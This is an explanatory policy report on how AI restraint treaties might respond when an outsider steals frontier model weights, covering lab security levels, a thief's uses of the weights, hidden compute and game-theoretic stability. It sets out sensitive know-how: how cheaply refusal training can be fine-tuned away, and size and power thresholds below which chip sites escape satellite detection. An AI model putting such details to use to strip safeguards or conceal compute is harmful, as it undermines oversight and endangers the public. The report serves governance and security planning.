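# How AI restraint agreements should respond when frontier weights are stolen

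## What is an AI restraint agreement, and what is weight theft?

An AI restraint agreement is an agreement among states, called signatories, to stop, cap or slow the development of frontier AI, meaning models that are among the most capable at a given time. Weight theft is the copying of a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, without the owner's permission. This report considers the case where several signatories keep their promises to one another, but an outsider, meaning a state or group that never signed, obtains one of their best models through weight theft.

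In December 2026, restraint agreements existed only as proposals. No one has seen signatories respond to a theft, so claims about what they would do have to rest on draft treaties, game theory, the history of arms control and security incidents at AI companies.

### What the thief takes

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers plus a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND that supplied most of the vocabulary here, uses "weights" for all the parameters that a model learns in training. Training means running huge amounts of data through the model and repeatedly adjusting the numbers until the outputs improve. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Both need computing power, or compute, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips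 for weeks or months, while a single answer takes a tiny fraction of that compute.

All that spending produces a file that can run to terabytes, but anyone with unthrottled access could copy it easily, as AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* points out. A thief can use the stolen weights at once. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with stealing research ideas, which are worth little to a thief who lacks the chips, data and engineers to act on them. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and train it further without doing any of the original research.

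A thief cannot return stolen weights in a way that anyone can verify. If someone steals a warhead, the owner has one fewer, and inspectors can, at least in principle, count those that remain. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice for some time, and each further copy takes only storage space. If the thief hands over a hard drive or wipes a server in front of witnesses, they still cannot confirm that no other copy exists. The wronged state therefore loses its most natural demand, which is the return of what was stolen.

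Chips, by contrast, are physical, expensive and countable, and every copy of a model needs chips to run. The main draft agreement relies on this.

### The MIRI draft

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide the fullest text of an AI restraint agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI expects a catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence, which is AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. Scher and colleagues therefore want to halt its development, possibly for decades.

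The draft measures training in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. Signatories would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they would have to submit the code and data beforehand and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Below 10^22 FLOP, they could train freely. The limit for post-training, which is further training of an existing model, would be lower, at 10^23 FLOP. This limit would apply to any training of a model older than the agreement.

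These thresholds are low. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the limit, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites an estimate that some 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025. The draft lets existing AI stay in use, so when it took effect, signatories would still be running models they could no longer build, and those are the models a thief would want.

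To enforce the FLOP limits, signatories would move every cluster of chips above 16 H100-equivalents into monitored sites. An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, and 16 of them cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. An H100 performs at most 990 trillion operations a second in the format the draft uses, so 16 of them at full speed need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At the half speed that Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates, they need about four years. A hidden cluster of that size is therefore too slow to break the main ban. The margin on post-training looks much thinner, because the same 16 chips reach 10^23 FLOP in ten weeks at full speed, or five months at half speed.

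Limits on chips alone would also become less effective over time. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year as methods improved, so the draft restricts some AI research too.

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would run all this by consensus. A technical body under the Council makes recommendations, which either country can veto. The technical body's director may change the FLOP thresholds immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. That power could matter in the first days after a theft. The draft also has articles on withdrawal and on the use of force against projects to build superintelligence.

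The United States and China would have reason to include other countries in a restraint agreement, because others could catch up while the two paused. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both paused without binding anyone else, the next closest actor would probably need a couple of years. Stealing frontier weights would let that actor catch up without the wait.

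Weight theft also bypasses the draft agreement's controls on training, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge are its main focus. They write that if a model already existed that was dangerous merely to run, governments would also have to control inference, and more invasively. Theft creates the same problem immediately, because an outsider who has the weights can run the model without training it. The agreement would also add places to steal from, because signatories would have to give the technical body copies of intermediate and final models from monitored training runs on request. The draft requires strong security in those places and bars inspectors from carrying storage devices out of training sites, but Scher and colleagues still list leaks through verification among their plan's drawbacks.

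### A slower race instead of a halt

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) sets out a rival design, Plan A, in a scenario that the group offers as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments intervene, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Introducing the scenario, Rodriguez and Cox describe a verified deal that allows economic growth to continue but bans runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI improves AI faster than people can follow. In the passage that Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes, companies in several countries continue scaling up, but slowly and under checks.

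A stolen model stays level with the signatories' best models for as long as a halt lasts. Under Plan A, the signatories keep building better models, so a stolen copy falls further behind each year, but thieves also have stronger models to target.

### What does not count as weight theft

People often confuse weight theft with distillation, which means capturing a model's outputs to train a different model (Townsend, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, 2026). US agencies accused six Chinese firms of doing this on a large scale (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). The distiller gets some of the model's abilities but none of its weights, and has to query the model many times. According to the security blog ai.rud.is, the AI company Anthropic counts an attack as successful if it collects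 roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and produces a real gain on tests of high-risk skills (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Needing that many queries gives the model's owner time to notice and close the accounts.

Unauthorised use also differs from weight theft, because a developer can revoke access to a model it hosts but not to stolen weights. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a key that let them query several Anthropic models, including the then-restricted Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of finding out, according to ai.rud.is, and they never accessed the weights.

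Open release, where a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, is as permanent as theft. Anthropic notes in a July 2026 position on open-weight models that nobody can withdraw weights once they are out. But with open release there is no thief to respond to, and the signatories get the model on the same day as everyone else.

The draft has a procedure for signatories that cheat by secretly training a forbidden model. The signatory must answer an inquiry within five days, and the Council can then impose extra monitoring or make it give up hardware. But when an outsider steals weights, every signatory may have kept its promises, in which case there is no signatory to discipline.

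### Who might do it

If the United States and China are both in the agreement, a rival state that steals weights would have to be a third power with a strong intelligence service. A patient attacker may be able to get in through a supplier with weak security. In a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic before heading the nonprofit Palisade Research, described how Chinese hackers accessed the designs of the American F-35 fighter by breaking into less secure contractors and working inward.

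A small state can buy hacking tools it lacks. The Israeli company NSO Group, for example, has sold governments software that takes over a phone without its owner clicking on anything. Criminal groups have succeeded with fewer resources. In 2022 Lapsus$, whose members Ladish describes as not far from a bunch of teenagers, stole source code from Microsoft and data from Nvidia after tricking people to get in.

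The most politically troublesome thief might be a state that depends on a signatory for arms, money or chips. The other signatories would immediately suspect that this signatory had deliberately let the state take the weights and then reported a theft, since a gift can look like a theft from outside.

### How well laboratories guard their weights

RAND's 2024 report sorted attackers into five classes and defined a security level for each. A laboratory is at a given level if it can probably stop the corresponding class of attacker.

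| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups, routine operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
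| 5 | The most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most here. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who reprint these definitions, add that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 level-4 operations a year. Such a state could therefore steal weights from a laboratory at level 3 even while pursuing other priorities.

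The leading laboratories are at about level 3. In February 2024, Ladish guessed that most of them were between levels 2 and 3. In May 2025, Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, thought most were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3. In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or just below it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official, went further, saying the two companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", as quoted by Mehta (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*.

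None of this is a published audit, and the two earlier figures are informed guesses, but they are hard to dismiss when Anthropic agrees. On ai.rud.is's reading, the company says in its August 2026 risk report that its protections can't handle sophisticated insiders or the best state hackers, and that no frontier developer meets that standard. A month later, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model, as CBS News reported in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Breaking into a company is far from stealing its weights, but it is how such a theft would start.

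Anthropic has defences against weights being copied out of its systems. Two people must approve any access to weights, and the company caps the rate at which data can leave. At a cap of, say, one megabyte a second, a one-terabyte file takes more than eleven days to transfer, which gives defenders a chance to notice. Anthropic nevertheless expects the problem to get harder, because it keeps adding data centres, some with less mature security than others, and attackers have better AI to work with. Every barrier to distillation also makes outright theft more attractive by comparison.

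Reaching level 5 would slow research, because a company would have to cut systems off from outside networks and give far fewer employees access to the weights. Ladish guessed that it would cost a third of a company's budget, and recognized that a company that spent this much would fall behind those that did not. A restraint agreement would weaken that excuse for settling for less security, because signatories that have promised not to race lose less by being slow.

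### What the signatories could do

If weights are stolen anyway, the signatories could respond in several ways. They could resume development together, lifting some or all of their limits so that the thief does not get ahead of them. They could impose sanctions and cut off the thief's supply of chips, which would punish the theft and may deter others. They could attempt containment by denying the stolen model computing power, hardening its likely targets or, at the extreme, disabling the sites that run it. If the harm is limited to a level they can tolerate, they could accept the loss and keep their limits unchanged. They could also tighten those limits so that there is less worth stealing in the future.

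## What can an outsider do with a stolen model?

An outsider with a stolen model can run it, remove its safeguards, and use it for cyberattacks, weapons work, or faster AI research. The damage each use can do depends heavily on the thief's hardware.

### Running the model

The thief first has to fit the weights into its chips' memory. Scher and colleagues would let people keep 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites. At 80 gigabytes each, these hold 1,280 gigabytes, enough for a one-terabyte model with some space left for the text it is processing. A three-terabyte model would need about 40 chips.

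With more chips, the thief can run more copies at once. Models generate text in tokens, fragments averaging about three-quarters of a word, and a common rule of thumb is that each token takes two operations per weight. If a one-terabyte file holds a trillion weights at one byte each, every token takes 2 × 10^12 operations (FLOP). An H100 chip is often idle while data loads, so suppose it performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, about 40% of its maximum. Sixteen chips then produce about 3,200 tokens a second, enough for 64 copies that each write 50 tokens a second. Ten thousand chips could run 40,000 copies. The true numbers could be much higher or lower, because fetching weights from memory slows real systems down, while many recent models use only some of their weights for each token.

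A thief probably can't make much money selling access to the model. Banerjee's blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?* argues that a state such as Russia has too few chips to compete with OpenAI on price. Selling access would also expose the theft, since a developer can train its model to react to a secret passphrase and then try the passphrase on any suspicious service. A state that steals weights is more likely to use them quietly.

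### Removing the safeguards

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. A developer that hosts its own model can also filter inputs and outputs and close the accounts of people who misuse it. A thief who runs a stolen copy avoids the filters and account closures, and can train away the refusals.

Training the stolen model to obey takes very little compute. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, three times as many as running the model. Training the trillion-weight model on 10,000 obedient answers of 1,000 tokens each would therefore take 6 × 10^19 FLOP, or under three hours on 16 chips. Adjusting all trillion weights would need more memory than 16 chips have, but the thief can leave them unchanged and train a small set of extra weights instead.

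The number of examples is a guess, but training on a hundred times as many would still take less than 10^22 FLOP, and the MIRI draft lets even signatories train below that level without telling anyone. Barnett and Scher (2025) conclude more generally in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI's list of research questions, that if a little further training can make a model dangerous, then the dangerous amount of compute is low. Signatories should therefore assume that a stolen model will do whatever the thief asks.

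### Cyberattacks and weapons

To carry out a cyberattack, the thief only has to run the model, and nobody else can cut off that copy or read its logs. The number of chips matters here mainly because it limits how many targets the thief can work on at once.

Extra chips help little with weapons work, because a handful of copies of the model can answer all the questions a weapons team can ask. The team also needs materials, a laboratory and people with hands-on experience, which chips cannot provide. A state with a weapons programme could therefore do more harm with a stolen model than a criminal gang with the same weights and chips.

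The danger from biological weapons may also last longer than the danger from cyberattacks. Scher and colleagues think defenders might eventually harden all critical computer systems, but they expect a period before then when AI can attack unhardened ones. They suggest that biological weapons may stay cheaper to use than to defend against. If Scher and colleagues are right, the signatories can reduce the cyber threat from a stolen model by patching the vulnerabilities it can exploit, perhaps using their own copies of the model to find them, but they have no comparable way to wait out a biological threat. This argument is about offence and defence in general, and no one has tested it on a stolen frontier model.

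### Training a better model

The thief may also want to improve the model. The table still assumes 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second for each H100. It uses 10^26 FLOP as a round figure for training a frontier model from scratch, although some runs are larger.

| Job | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train from scratch, 10^26 FLOP | 500 years | 8 years | 289 days |
| Train an existing model further, 10^24 FLOP | 5 years | 29 days | 3 days |
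| Train an existing model further, 10^23 FLOP | 6 months | 3 days | 7 hours |

A thief who steals the weights avoids the cost in the first row. The thief still has to pay for any further training, but that costs at most a hundredth as much. A group with 1,000 chips, too few to build the original in a useful time, can give the stolen copy substantial extra training in a month.

Nobody knows how much 10^24 FLOP of further training would improve a frontier model, and Barnett and Scher list this among their open questions. The MIRI draft caps further training at 10^23 FLOP, but the cap does not bind an outsider. The draft includes the cap because many older models are already public, and although signatories can't stop people from running them, they can prevent anyone under their authority from changing them much.

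### Speeding up AI research

Banerjee thinks the best model to steal is an unreleased one that greatly speeds up AI research. He imagines a future OpenAI model that makes the company's researchers five times as productive. A country that stole it could get the same help and might overtake its rivals.

The weights reveal the model's architecture but little about how the developer made it. RAND describes that know-how as scattered across code, documents, messages and people's heads, which makes it far harder to contain than weights, but a thief doesn't get it all in one file. But if the developer trained the model on internal documents, the thief could ask the model about them. Banerjee also suspects that anyone able to steal the weights will have taken many of the secrets.

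Research needs chips both to run the model and to test its ideas. A model that does five times as much thinking does not give the thief five times as many chips for experiments, so progress should speed up by less than a factor of five. People disagree about how much less. When the AI Futures Project announced Plan A, one commenter predicted that researchers would find an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. Another estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale compute. Neither commenter gave evidence that would settle the question.

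If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling threefold each year, the eight-year job for 1,000 chips would take less than eleven months if the thief started it two years later. A whole industry with enormous computing resources achieved that rate, and a lone thief would probably be slower even with a stolen model's help. But progress can also jump. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, and they worry that another such jump would come with little warning.

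### Why a freeze makes stolen weights more valuable

When developers are racing, a stolen model goes out of date. By one estimate from September 2026, the best freely downloadable models were six to eight months behind the best private ones. A thief who stole the leading model that month could expect to download one as good by the spring of 2027. Banerjee mentions states that might pay over $100 million for stolen weights, but doubts the weights are worth that price if free models are only a couple of months behind. The model's owner can also respond by releasing a better model.

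Under a freeze, the signatories' companies can neither train a better model nor publish one, so the stolen copy keeps its value. Only the thief can improve it substantially, because a signatory under the MIRI draft could train the same model further with at most 10^23 FLOP, while a thief with 1,000 chips could use ten times that in a month. This argument is based on the terms of a draft agreement.

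A freeze also helps the defenders. They have the original and far more chips to run it on, and they can test it to learn what the thief's copy can do. In a race, new models with new abilities arrive every few months, but under a freeze the defenders can work on one known threat until the thief improves the copy. How soon that happens depends on the thief's chips and skill.

### Breakout time

In arms control, breakout time is how long a capable team would need to turn what it has into something dangerous. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough fissile material for a bomb, so that other states could notice an attempt and respond. In May 2025, Barnett and Scher applied the term to AI, using it for the time an actor needs to carry out a prohibited activity.

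A proposal from September 2026, written ahead of a planned summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, would build an AI pause around breakout time. It would limit models and chips so that a skilled, well-funded team always stayed at least two to three years from dangerous AI, meaning AI that can improve itself with no human help or enable a biological attack on people. Its author asks for that margin to ensure at least one year in practice, because AI progress is hard to predict. A better AI model also speeds up work on its successor, whereas a kilogram of enriched uranium does not help enrich the next.

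Under this approach, a stronger permitted model requires a tighter cap on chips. The author suggests, as an illustration, that allowing GPT-6 with a given number of chips might carry about the same risk as allowing the weaker Claude Fable 5.0 with twice as many. The author also guessed that, at the pace of progress in September 2026, AI able to improve itself unaided was one to two years away. If that guess is right, a pause would have to lengthen breakout time before it could hold it steady.

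Weight theft immediately shortens the thief's breakout time. Suppose an outsider is two years behind the frontier, and a frontier team would need another two years to reach dangerous AI. The outsider is then four years away. Stealing the frontier weights cuts this to two years if the outsider also has a frontier team's chips and skills, and by less if it doesn't. Lowering the signatories' own limits afterwards does not reverse the thief's gain.

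Chips matter as much as weights here. Scher and colleagues think that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild enough to reach superintelligence. Their draft keeps the chips so that people can keep using existing AI, even though this shortens the breakout time.

### How much compute could someone hide?

Plan A's median estimate is that a competent secret project in China could divert about 0.5% of the world's AI compute. It expects a similar figure for the United States, but that estimate is based on less study. In one branch of Plan A's scenario, the secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, when the world has 200 million and uses roughly half of them for AI research.

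Even 0.5% of the world's AI chips is a lot for someone with stolen weights. Roughly 20 million AI chips existed at a recent count, so 0.5% would be about 100,000 chips, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 29 days.

But the estimate is for a signatory that diverts chips it already has, while an outsider that stole a model would have to buy, smuggle or rent them. In the discussion of Plan A, one commenter expected that the American and Chinese governments could hide larger projects than outsiders could, which seems right. For most outsiders, 0.5% is probably too high.

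Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Plan A's designers, gives a further reason for optimism in the interview that Rodriguez and Cox introduce. He argues that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that states could declare, and that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open projects. His argument is strongest if the open projects keep advancing, as they do under Plan A. Under a halt, even a slow secret project could get ahead. Even under Plan A, one of the designers sees about a 20% risk that a secret project would overtake the open ones or come close enough to force them to act.

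Plan A also estimates how much AI progress would leak to secret projects under three levels of secrecy. It assumes that half of progress comes from ideas and data and half from training compute, whose results are stored in the weights. The share of progress that leaks is therefore the average of the share of ideas that leaks and the share of weights that leaks. The last column, which is not one of Plan A's estimates, applies the same calculation to a case where a thief gets all the weights.

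| Secrecy regime | Ideas and data leaked | Weights leaked | Total leaked | Total if all the weights leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies publish their training code and algorithms | 67% | 10% | 38% | 84% |
| Selected auditors see them and pass on safety findings | 47% | 1% | 24% | 74% |
| Auditors see them but can tell outsiders almost nothing | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 57% |

The designers' table labels the first column of figures as the share defended, but their totals only work if the figures are the share that leaks. The estimates are personal judgements, and the even split between ideas and compute is an assumption. Still, the calculation suggests that keeping ideas secret helps much less once the weights are stolen. The strictest regime leaks less than a fifth as much as the most open one before a theft, but about two-thirds as much afterwards.

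### Finding hidden chips

The signatories would want to know how many chips the thief has. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre can get before known detection methods fail, and concludes that satellites reliably spot sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s.

Analysts find AI data centres in satellite images mainly by looking for cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers, which only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have. A site with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets. One with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container and has no distinctive features from outside.

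The evidence for the 10-megawatt line is thin. It comes from a single image classifier, which found every site above the line in its sample and missed all four below it, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may well do better, but the sites in the sample were not concealed. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even 10,000 to 100,000 chips could go undetected if someone concealed the site, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

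Electricity records have similar limits. A site with 10,000 chips draws a steady 10 megawatts, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. A site with 100 chips is indistinguishable from millions of medium-sized commercial customers.

Another approach is to follow the chips from the factory. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI has located only 15% of the chips, though it searched only for large sites.

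Smugglers can move large numbers of chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide largely because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected.

A thief who only wants to run the model needs far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months, as part of larger contracts with little-known suppliers. An outsider with similar suppliers could collect enough chips to run a large stolen model without attracting much notice.

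### When the harm has a ceiling

A theft is a bounded loss if the signatories can tolerate the most harm it could cause while keeping their limits. The harm from the model as it stands must therefore be tolerable even with its safeguards removed and as many copies running as the thief's chips allow. The signatories can investigate this by removing the safeguards from their own copy and testing it. If they find that a few copies could help a state make a biological weapon it could not otherwise make, a shortage of chips won't limit the harm.

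The thief must also have too few chips to train something much more dangerous before anyone can stop it. At 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, one H100 does about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. The table uses that figure to show roughly how many chips a thief can have before its training time drops below the two or three years in the September 2026 proposal. Nobody knows how much training would make a given stolen model dangerous, so the table covers three possible amounts.

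| Further training needed to reach dangerous AI | Most chips for two years' warning | Most chips for three years' warning |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 40 | 26 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 400 | 260 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,000 | 2,600 |

All of these numbers are well below the 10,000 chips at which satellites can reliably detect a site. Even the largest of these sites would draw only about 4 megawatts. Satellite images alone therefore can't show that a theft is bounded, and the signatories would also need sales records, informants or inspections. They could be fairly confident about a small state whose chip purchases they can trace, but much less confident about one with a large domestic chip industry or good smugglers.

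Better methods would lower these numbers further. If the thief spent the first year on research and achieved the usual threefold saving in compute, it could finish the 10^26 FLOP job within two years on about 2,600 chips instead of 4,000. The ceiling is therefore more secure if the thief took only the weights and not the research secrets, and if the model doesn't help much with AI research.

Finally, the thief has to keep the model to itself. If it sells or publishes the weights, the signatories have to count the chips of everyone outside the agreement who gets a copy. Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to publish the weights, because it would face diplomatic consequences once the theft became known. Hackers who believe all AI should be open might publish them on principle.

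## Why could one theft end mutual restraint?

Even a theft that does limited harm can end a restraint agreement, because each signatory's willingness to hold back depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theorists often study such agreements as a prisoner's dilemma. Both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both cheat, but each does best by cheating while the other cooperates.

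### Restraint as a repeated game

Suppose each of two signatories can either restrain its AI development or race. The table shows one signatory's payoff for a single period, say a year. The numbers are invented, and their order matters more than their size.

| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 5 | 1 |

If the signatories chose only once, both would race, because racing leaves each better off whatever the other does. Each would get 1, although both could have had 3 through mutual restraint.

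But they choose again every year, so cheating today can hurt them later. How much that matters depends on the discount factor, δ, which is how much a payoff next year counts today. At δ = 0.8, a payoff of 1 counts as 0.8 if it comes next year and 0.64 if it comes the year after. A payoff of 1 every year, starting now, adds up to 1/(1 − δ), which is 5.

Suppose each signatory restrains until the other races, and then races forever. Restraint is worth 3/(1 − δ). A signatory that cheats gets 5 now and 1 in every later period, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both values by (1 − δ) shows that restraint is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At δ = 0.8, restraint is worth 15 and cheating is worth 9, so the agreement looks safe.

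### What a theft does to the bargain

Suppose a theft permanently lowers the payoff from mutual restraint by L, from 3 to 3 − L. The condition becomes 3 − L ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ (2 + L)/4. At δ = 0.8, restraint survives only if L is at most 1.2, which is 40% of the original payoff.

Both signatories would still prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing until L reaches 2, but when L is between 1.2 and 2, each would gain by breaking the agreement first.

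L includes only the harm that a signatory could avoid by racing. Suppose criminals would use the stolen model to attack hospitals whether or not the signatories raced. The attacks would lower all four payoffs by the same amount. If that amount is 1, the required discount factor is (4 − 2)/(4 − 0), which is still 0.5. A very harmful theft can therefore leave the agreement as stable as before, but leaders may abandon it after a theft that has harmed nobody if they conclude that restraint is letting the thief overtake them.

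MIRI lists several ways countries outside its proposed agreement could make membership less attractive. They might have a more capable model than the signatories, and their companies might undercut companies that bear the cost of the limits. Monitoring them also costs money, which is hardest on small countries. In MIRI's view, a single reckless project outside the agreement could make everyone else's sacrifices pointless. Weight theft could quickly turn an outside country that lags in AI into that kind of threat.

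How long the damage lasts matters as much as its size. If a theft lowers the payoff from restraint for only one period, after which it returns to 3, the agreement can survive a loss of up to 6, five times the loss it can survive if the damage is permanent. A response that ends the damage quickly may therefore save an agreement that would not survive the same damage for years. Permanent losses from repeated thefts add up. If each theft permanently lowered the payoff by 1, the agreement would survive the first but not the second.

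A theft also means that a smaller increase in the temptation to cheat can end restraint. At δ = 0.8 and with no theft, the payoff for racing alone could rise from 5 to 11 before restraint broke down. After a theft with L = 1, restraint is worth 10 in total, and that payoff can rise only to 6.

That temptation may well grow under Plan A, which holds back software while the stock of chips keeps growing. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The plan's designers estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A signatory that broke the deal could therefore set off an explosion about 25 times as fast in 2033 as in 2030, and about 600 times as fast in 2040. If Forethought is right, the agreement could survive a theft in its first year that might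 end it in its tenth.

### Tolerating a theft or racing

Signatories can decide in advance what a theft would mean for the agreement. Suppose each period ends with a 10% chance of a theft that sets L at 1, and that later thefts have no further effect. Let V be the value of the agreement before any theft, and keep δ at 0.8.

If thefts never happen, V is 3/0.2 = 15.

If the signatories tolerate the first theft, they get 2 a period afterwards, worth 10 in total. So V = 3 + 0.8 × (0.9V + 0.1 × 10), which simplifies to 0.28V = 3.8, and V is about 13.6.

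If the first theft triggers permanent racing, they get 1 per period afterwards, which is worth 5. So V = 3 + 0.8 × (0.9V + 0.1 × 5), which simplifies to 0.28V = 3.4, and V is about 12.1.

At the start, the difference is only 1.5, because a theft may be years away and the signatories discount the future. On the day of the theft, the choice is between 10 and 5. Negotiators could easily accept a clause that lets signatories leave after any theft, since even that agreement is worth more than the 9 they would get by cheating immediately. But with a 10% risk of theft per period, it would have only a 35% chance of lasting ten periods.

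The game has only two players, whereas the agreement might have dozens. It also treats each player as a single decision-maker, but Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that private companies own the American laboratories and data centres, and that Congress, the courts and the states all have a say in what happens to them. A president facing an election might also discount the future far more heavily than the country does.

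The game also lets a signatory race on equal terms in the period after it was cheated. With advanced AI, a head start might decide the contest permanently, and the threat of future racing would then no longer deter cheating. Setting a higher payoff for racing alone captures part of this, but no number represents a permanent loss well.

On the other hand, the game may exaggerate the temptation to race. If leaders came to share MIRI's fear of superintelligence and put the payoff for racing alone at 2 instead of 5, neither would want to race while the other held back, however impatient they were. In this situation, which game theorists call a stag hunt, a leader might still race if they thought the other was about to.

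The game described so far also assumes that each signatory can see what the other has done, but this may be the hardest thing to establish after a theft.

### When cheating and bad luck look alike

Edward Green and Robert Porter studied a similar problem among companies in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). In their model, the members of a cartel agree to limit output to keep prices high. Each member sees the market price but not how much the others produce. When the price drops, the members can't tell whether somebody cheated by selling more or demand fell.

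Green and Porter showed that a cartel can survive this if its members fix a trigger price in advance. Whenever the price falls below the trigger, they all produce at the competitive level for a set number of periods and then go back to limiting output. Cheating doesn't pay, because extra output makes a price war more likely.

Price wars break out even when no cartel member has cheated. Everyone had good reason to comply, so the members can work out that weak demand almost certainly caused the fall in price. They fight the price war anyway, because cheating would become profitable if they forgave every fall in price.

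Weight theft resembles a fall in price in a cartel, which members can see without knowing whether one of them cheated. The other signatories can learn that an outsider has the weights, but not whether the owner guarded them properly. A signatory could quietly save money and trouble by neglecting security, and the others would encourage that if they excused every theft as bad luck.

With the earlier numbers, suppose that lax security for one period raises the chance of theft in that period from 10% to 30%. The lax signatory's expected loss is 0.8 × 0.2 times the fall in value when a theft happens. If the others tolerate thefts, the value falls from 13.6 to 10, so the expected loss is 0.57. A signatory that gains more than this from lax security will choose it. The table compares three responses, again with L = 1 after the theft.

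| Response to a theft | Value of the agreement beforehand | Largest gain from lax security that it deters |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerate it | 13.6 | 0.57 |
| Race for two periods, then restrain again | 13.1 | 0.78 |
| Race for good | 12.1 | 1.14 |

The temporary suspension gives up about a third as much value as permanent racing and deters more carelessness than tolerance does. None of these three responses would deter a signatory that expected a large gain, for example from secretly giving the model to an ally.

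Others have compared restraint agreements to cartels. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would enforce standards that make military AI look different from civilian AI. Vaynman and Volpe think ordinary arms control suits AI badly because military and civilian uses are so entangled that inspectors would need access to both military and economic secrets.

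But racing is harder to reverse than a price war. Companies can lower output again, while signatories that raced for two years would have stronger models, more knowledge and more to steal. The calculation above leaves out these lasting effects, because in it the payoff from restraint returns to 2. Green and Porter's idea therefore works best with penalties that signatories can undo, such as extra inspections or the temporary loss of a privilege under the agreement. Unlike cartel members in Green and Porter's model, signatories may also be able to find out who was careless, and could then penalize only that signatory.

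### Suspicion between the signatories

A signatory that suspects the other of helping the thief will worry that the other is about to race, which is more urgent than lax security. If the other does race, a signatory that holds back gets a payoff of 0 this period.

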